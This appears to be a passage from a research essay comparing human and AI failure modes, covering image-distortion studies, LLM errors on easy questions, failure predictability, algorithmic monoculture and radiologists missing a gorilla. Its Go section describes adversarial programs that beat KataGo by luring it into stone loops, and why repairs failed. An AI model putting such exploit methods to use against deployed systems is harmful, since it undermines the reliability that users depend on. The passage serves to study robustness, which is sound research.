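Three years later the gap had mostly closed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. Larger training sets made the biggest difference, more than new model designs.

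People and models still made different mistakes. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 pictures right. They agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. By chance they would agree on 82% of the pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they share five of their ten mistakes, they agree on 90%, and the error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It would be 1 if they shared all ten mistakes and slightly below 0 if they shared none.

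Most models made mistakes similar to each other's, even when their designs were quite different, but these mistakes were unlike people's. Xu and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2026 and found that no model they tested agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with each other, and that people's accuracy varied less from one kind of distortion to another than the models' did. A picture can evidently be far from normal for a machine but not for a person, or the reverse, so no single scale of unfamiliarity fits both.

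### New distortions for newer models

The models of 2021 may have improved because their larger training sets already contained blurry and noisy pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues designed their six distortions to rule out this explanation. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, and another covers it with patches from other images. The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 university students.

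The best models matched or beat the best people overall. These models did much better than people when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that redraws the picture in bent vertical lines.

To check that the pictures were solvable, the researchers also trained one model on the new distortions, which raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on the pictures with stickers. The pictures therefore contained enough information to identify many more of the objects, though the model may have used clues that a person couldn't.

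This is strong evidence against the idea that image classifiers always collapse on distortions they have not seen. But the comparison slightly favors the models. For each distortion, it compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, and a larger group is more likely to include one that is lucky or well suited to the test. It also allows a different model to be chosen for each distortion, while a hospital or a car maker has to choose one model in advance.

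### Children, and how much experience people need

If people's robustness came mainly from years of looking at imperfect images, young children should be much less robust. Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, turning the experiment into a game to keep the children interested.

Children aged 4 to 6 recognised fewer objects than adults did, but noise reduced their scores by about the same proportion. Much of the difference came from particular objects, such as clocks. In undistorted pictures, the children recognised 36% of the clocks and adults 97%, but the children recognised cars and aeroplanes nearly as well as adults did. The children seemed to know fewer kinds of objects rather than see worse through noise.

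Huber and colleagues then compared how many images children and models had seen. The most robust model did about as well on distorted pictures as teenagers aged 13 to 15. It had processed 7.2 billion images in training, many of them repeats, while the teenagers had seen at most about 780 million, counting every eye movement as a new image.

Lifetime experience therefore doesn't seem to fully explain human robustness. It may still explain most of it, since even a four-year-old has been looking at the world for tens of millions of seconds. The result also doesn't show how much of children's ability is inherited. If evolution counts as training, the 780 million figure leaves out a large amount of the teenagers' training.

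### Objects in unusual poses

Whether people or models recognize objects better can depend on how long people may look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models computer-generated pictures of 51 kinds of object, either upright or turned at odd angles. Both chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. The last column applies the relative-drop formula, with 50% as the untrained score.

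| | Upright | Unusual pose | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | None |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% | 20% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% | 51% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 5% |

Odd angles did not reduce people's accuracy when they had unlimited time, which in practice meant about two seconds. When they had only 40 milliseconds, odd angles cut their advantage over guessing in half. The same people would therefore seem robust or brittle depending on how much time the experiment gave them.

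Part of the gap between the networks and people comes from how the researchers chose the pictures. Nearly half of the unusual poses had fooled another network, EfficientNet, and networks tend to make similar mistakes. The gap was smaller on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, but the five networks still averaged 80%, while people with unlimited time were almost perfect.

Gemini is the exception. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell whether it reasons about the two names in a more human way or had learned from different pictures. Without access to its training data, we don't know whether these poses were out-of-distribution for Gemini. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may now match it.

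### What a fair comparison requires

The right time limit depends on what is being tested. Geirhos and colleagues showed pictures briefly because their networks process an image in a single pass, while the brain can keep working on it. This makes sense for testing whether a network resembles the first moments of human vision, but it is unfair for testing whether a person or a machine is better at recognising a stretcher lying on its side, because people can normally look for as long as they like. Likewise, a reasoning model should have time to write out its steps if the person has paper.

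People and machines also need to understand the task equally well. The networks in the 2018 experiments had learned 1,000 categories, over a hundred of which were breeds of dog. Most people couldn't have named the breeds even if they saw the dogs just as well, so Geirhos and colleagues grouped the answers into 16 everyday categories.

Motivation matters only for people, but a lack of it can make them look much worse at a task than they are. Someone who earns the same amount whatever their score may stop trying by the hundredth distorted picture, and we would mistake the resulting errors for brittleness. Li, Klein and colleagues paid a bonus for good scores.

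The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a more general version of this point in 2020 by distinguishing competence, which is what a person or machine can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A low score can come from an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a picture shown too briefly. Firestone argued that researchers should give people and machines similar obstacles before concluding that one lacks an ability the other has.

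The choice of test cases can also decide the result. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that human recognition fell by 71 percentage points at the last step, while that of machine vision programs fell by only 14. But Ullman and colleagues had chosen that step because people failed there. When a network's failures determined the step, the network's recognition fell more than people's did.

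Researchers must also say which people they mean. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Researchers can easily do this by accident, for example by comparing a single model with whichever person did best on each question. The average person, the expert and the combined efforts of a group are all reasonable standards, but a model may meet one and fall short of another.

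None of these vision experiments tested experts as defined here. Everyone who can see has had years of practice at recognising chairs and dogs, but the students in these studies were not far above average at it. Their results are good evidence of how well ordinary people cope with distorted pictures. To learn about experts, researchers could show radiologists and medical software the same scans, first clear and then distorted, and give the radiologists as much time as they would have at work.

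## Whether AI failures are stranger than human ones

Critics often object less to how much AI fails than to how odd its failures look. Vision models can match people's accuracy on distorted pictures and still make different mistakes, so we can't infer which cases a system fails on from how much its accuracy drops. Oddness is vague, but we can check whether failures fall on hard cases, whether people can predict them, whether a weak opponent can exploit them, and whether many systems share them.

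### Failures on easy questions

Early language models sometimes failed at easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones of the same kind, whereas a person who can add two 50-digit numbers can surely add 3,913 and 92. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families, up to GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by using people's own expectations to estimate the percentage of people who would get it wrong.

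The models usually did better on questions that people considered easier, but on most tasks they were not reliably correct even on the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

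People would also get some of the easy questions wrong. On the same scale, about 18% of people would fail to turn "efe" into a word, and 35% would get 24,427 + 7,120 wrong. So the lack of an error-free range doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. Models are odd because they could solve very hard problems and still miss simple ones.

Some apparent AI failures on easy questions come from mistakes in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions from popular tests. On one test, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned test.

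Newer models still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy. On the problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. *TuringSpace* (2026) used different puzzles, which resemble the tests websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, solved 74.1% of them, while people solved 94.1%.

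How hard an exam question is for humans is a poor predictor of whether models get it wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the right and wrong answers of more than 20 models to estimate how hard questions were for the models. These estimates matched the questions' difficulty for students only weakly, and many questions that were hard for students were trivial for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also reports mostly weak correlations between human measures of difficulty and models' results.

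These findings seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that how hard humans found a question predicted models' success well. The results probably differ because their questions covered a much wider range of difficulty. A 100-digit sum is harder than a two-digit one for anyone, but two questions from the same medical exam may differ only in which facts they require.

Task length is another measure of difficulty, and by this measure models' failures look more predictable than people's. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) compares the length of task completed 80% of the time with the length completed half the time. The first is about 20% of the second for GPT-4 and later models, and 4% for people. If a model and a person each complete half of all ten-hour tasks, the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, but the person would reach 80% only on 24-minute tasks. People therefore fail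 more often than models on tasks much shorter than those they complete half the time, though they also succeed more often on much longer ones.

### The car wash and the red herring

One easy question became famous in 2026. A Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

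*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a more careful test, which compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right.

The researchers then varied the distance. The models favoured driving more as the distance grew, much as they did when the question was about going to a coffee shop. Needing the car at the destination made them favour driving somewhat more, but did not determine their answers. When the researchers hid the distance, every model shifted towards driving.

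This mistake resembles the Einstellung effect. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, just as a smothered mate is usually a good way to win. But the test required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning first, so it measured the models' initial answers. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples of Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake in full replies that list reasons for walking.

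Irrelevant details can also make a model fail problems it would otherwise solve. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points overall, and by about 21 points on problems that a model had solved at least half the time without the red herring. The second figure is a better measure of the damage because accuracy can't fall on problems a model never solves. The red herring did the most harm on problems the models rated as easy.

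### Predicting where a model will fail

People decide what to use a model for partly by generalising from the answers they have seen, just as a manager who sees a new accountant handle a difficult tax return will trust them with a simple one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models.

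Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, since an answer about a television comedy is little evidence of ability in arithmetic. They were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

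These inferences could mislead people badly. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. The model also kept track of who was playing where in one story about a football team but failed on an almost identical story.

A more capable model can therefore be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who trusts the second model equally with all three subjects will get wrong answers a third of the time, while a user who trusts the first with only arithmetic will get none.

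To compare real models, the researchers trained a small program to predict people's beliefs and scored each belief against the model's actual answer:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the predicted belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight α sets how much misplaced trust matters. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model when more than 50% sure, and an α of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1:

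| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | User needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of eight models when mistakes were penalized lightly and worst when they were penalized heavily. The gap in the last column is tiny, though, and may not mean GPT-4's failures were any odder. When wrong answers count for so much, the score mostly reflects how confident people were in a model on the questions it got wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. GPT-4 answers more questions correctly, so people see more right answers and trust it more on everything, including the questions it will miss.

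The study also didn't test how well people predict the failures of human experts, which can be hard to predict too. Chess experts, for example, badly overestimated how many players of about their own strength would find the shorter checkmate.

According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people seem to expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. The same assumption is reasonable for people, since someone who is good at calculus can nearly always add.

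Checking each answer doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, and for most tasks, people didn't reliably catch the wrong ones at any level of difficulty. Early models often gave no answer, which made their failures obvious, but later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

Failures that surprise users may still be predictable. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated what each question demanded, such as knowledge or reasoning. These ratings predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, even on new kinds of task.

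*TuringSpace* also suggests that models' failures follow a pattern. Each task came in three versions, and GPT-6 Astra solved all three for 58.4% of the tasks. If its failures had been random, it would have solved all three for only 41% (0.741³). People solved all three for 84.8%, close to the 83% that random failures would produce. Astra failed more often than people, but its failures were more concentrated in particular tasks, which a user could learn to avoid.

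### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a freely available program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program specifically to beat KataGo. It trained by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could look up which moves KataGo's network favoured. This training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

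The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it lost to human amateurs. No single Go rating for the attacker fits both results. On a chess-style scale, a 97.3% score would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, which is far above the amateurs who beat the attacker.

The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a large loop of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until just before it loses the loop, often until one move before. Searching further ahead helps only a little. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

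One of the researchers learned the trick by studying the games, and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He was a Go expert, so this doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. But even a novice can easily learn to defend against the attack, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

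KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such loops. The original attack soon stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attacks against later versions. They also tested two other repairs, which were to have the attacker and defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds, and to use a Go program with a different type of neural network.

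| Repair | New attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on loops, December 2023 version | A loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on loops, December 2023 version | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on loops, May 2024 version | A larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A loop, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
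| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A loop, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | A loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped, but none of them removed the weakness. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board* that the first attack in the table won only 27% of games when the defender searched 65,536.

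We don't know what an attacker would find by playing thousands of games against a grandmaster who never learned from them, because no human can be tested that way. A human who lost a large loop of stones in one game would be on guard in the next, while the copy of KataGo could not learn between games.

This defence of KataGo is only partly convincing, because its developer and Tseng's team did let it learn from many games with loops. The retrained programs still lost to loops of a slightly different shape. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. Go is therefore the best evidence that an AI system can fail in a way that a human expert would not, though these programs date from 2024 or earlier.

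### Copies, and experts with the same training

If three doctors each misdiagnose 10% of patients, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong about only 2.8%:

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028

Three copies of one model that always give the same answer will all be wrong on the full 10%. Computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that institutions that all use the same model lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. A patient whom the model misdiagnoses at one hospital will get the same wrong diagnosis at another hospital that uses it.

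Using models from different companies helps if their mistakes differ. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, the scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. On 14 tasks their scores differed by at least 40 points, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six. The six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* also solved mostly different problems. But all seven models in the programming test scored below 3% on the hardest task, so adding a second model would not have helped there.

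We also need to be careful about concluding that two models share too many mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that they may agree just because they both find the same questions hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. Each scores 75% overall, so chance alone would predict that they agree (both right or both wrong) on 62.5% of questions. But if their mistakes are unrelated within each group of questions, they will agree on 70.5%. The usual formula would then give an error consistency of 0.21, although neither model influenced the other and they have no special weakness in common. The same caution applies to agreement between people.

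Human experts also share mistakes when they have learned the same things. Nearly all the physicians in the 1982 report on mammograms made the same mistake, so asking three of them would hardly have helped. The chess players who missed the shorter checkmate had all learned the same famous trick. Still, experts differ more than copies of a model do, because each has seen different cases and had different teachers. A hospital can get this variety by finding a doctor who trained elsewhere, but not by running a second copy of the same model.

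### The gorilla in the lung scan

Some human failures would look absurd in a machine. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report the gorilla, though they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. People without medical training did no better.

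Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on something else. Expertise may make it worse. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss the gorilla when it was large.

Robson and Tangen see missing the gorilla as a sign of skill, because experts filter out what doesn't matter to the task. The gorilla was largely irrelevant to matching the prints, and the radiologists' job was to find nodules. By contrast, the models that fell for a red herring in the economics exam failed to ignore something irrelevant. It would be inconsistent to call a model brittle for using an irrelevant detail and a radiologist brittle for overlooking one.

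Failing to notice something unexpected is harder to excuse when it matters. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes studies in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass. In another experiment, reported in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. Although they were looking for danger, 10% did not notice a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it.

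Defenders of AI can reply that human failures seem natural only because we know people well. Most of us have failed to hear someone speak while we were searching for our keys, so the radiologists' mistake makes sense once we hear the explanation. To someone familiar only with computers, a doctor who looks straight at a gorilla on a scan and doesn't see it might seem as strange as a chatbot that advises walking to the car wash.

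Some evidence supports this reply. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers changed single words in everyday questions about cause and effect so that the right answer changed. People and 46 language models made similar mistakes, and the models' mistakes were very consistent with one another. A reader who didn't know that people had made these errors too might take them for typical machine failures.

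But familiarity has practical value even if it only makes failures seem less strange. Because people know that drivers get tired and doctors get distracted, they have introduced rest breaks, checklists and second opinions. Users could learn models' weaknesses in the same way, though each new model may make some of that knowledge outdated. Familiarity can't explain the Go results, because KataGo's developer knew about the loops and trained the program on them, and it still lost to new ones.
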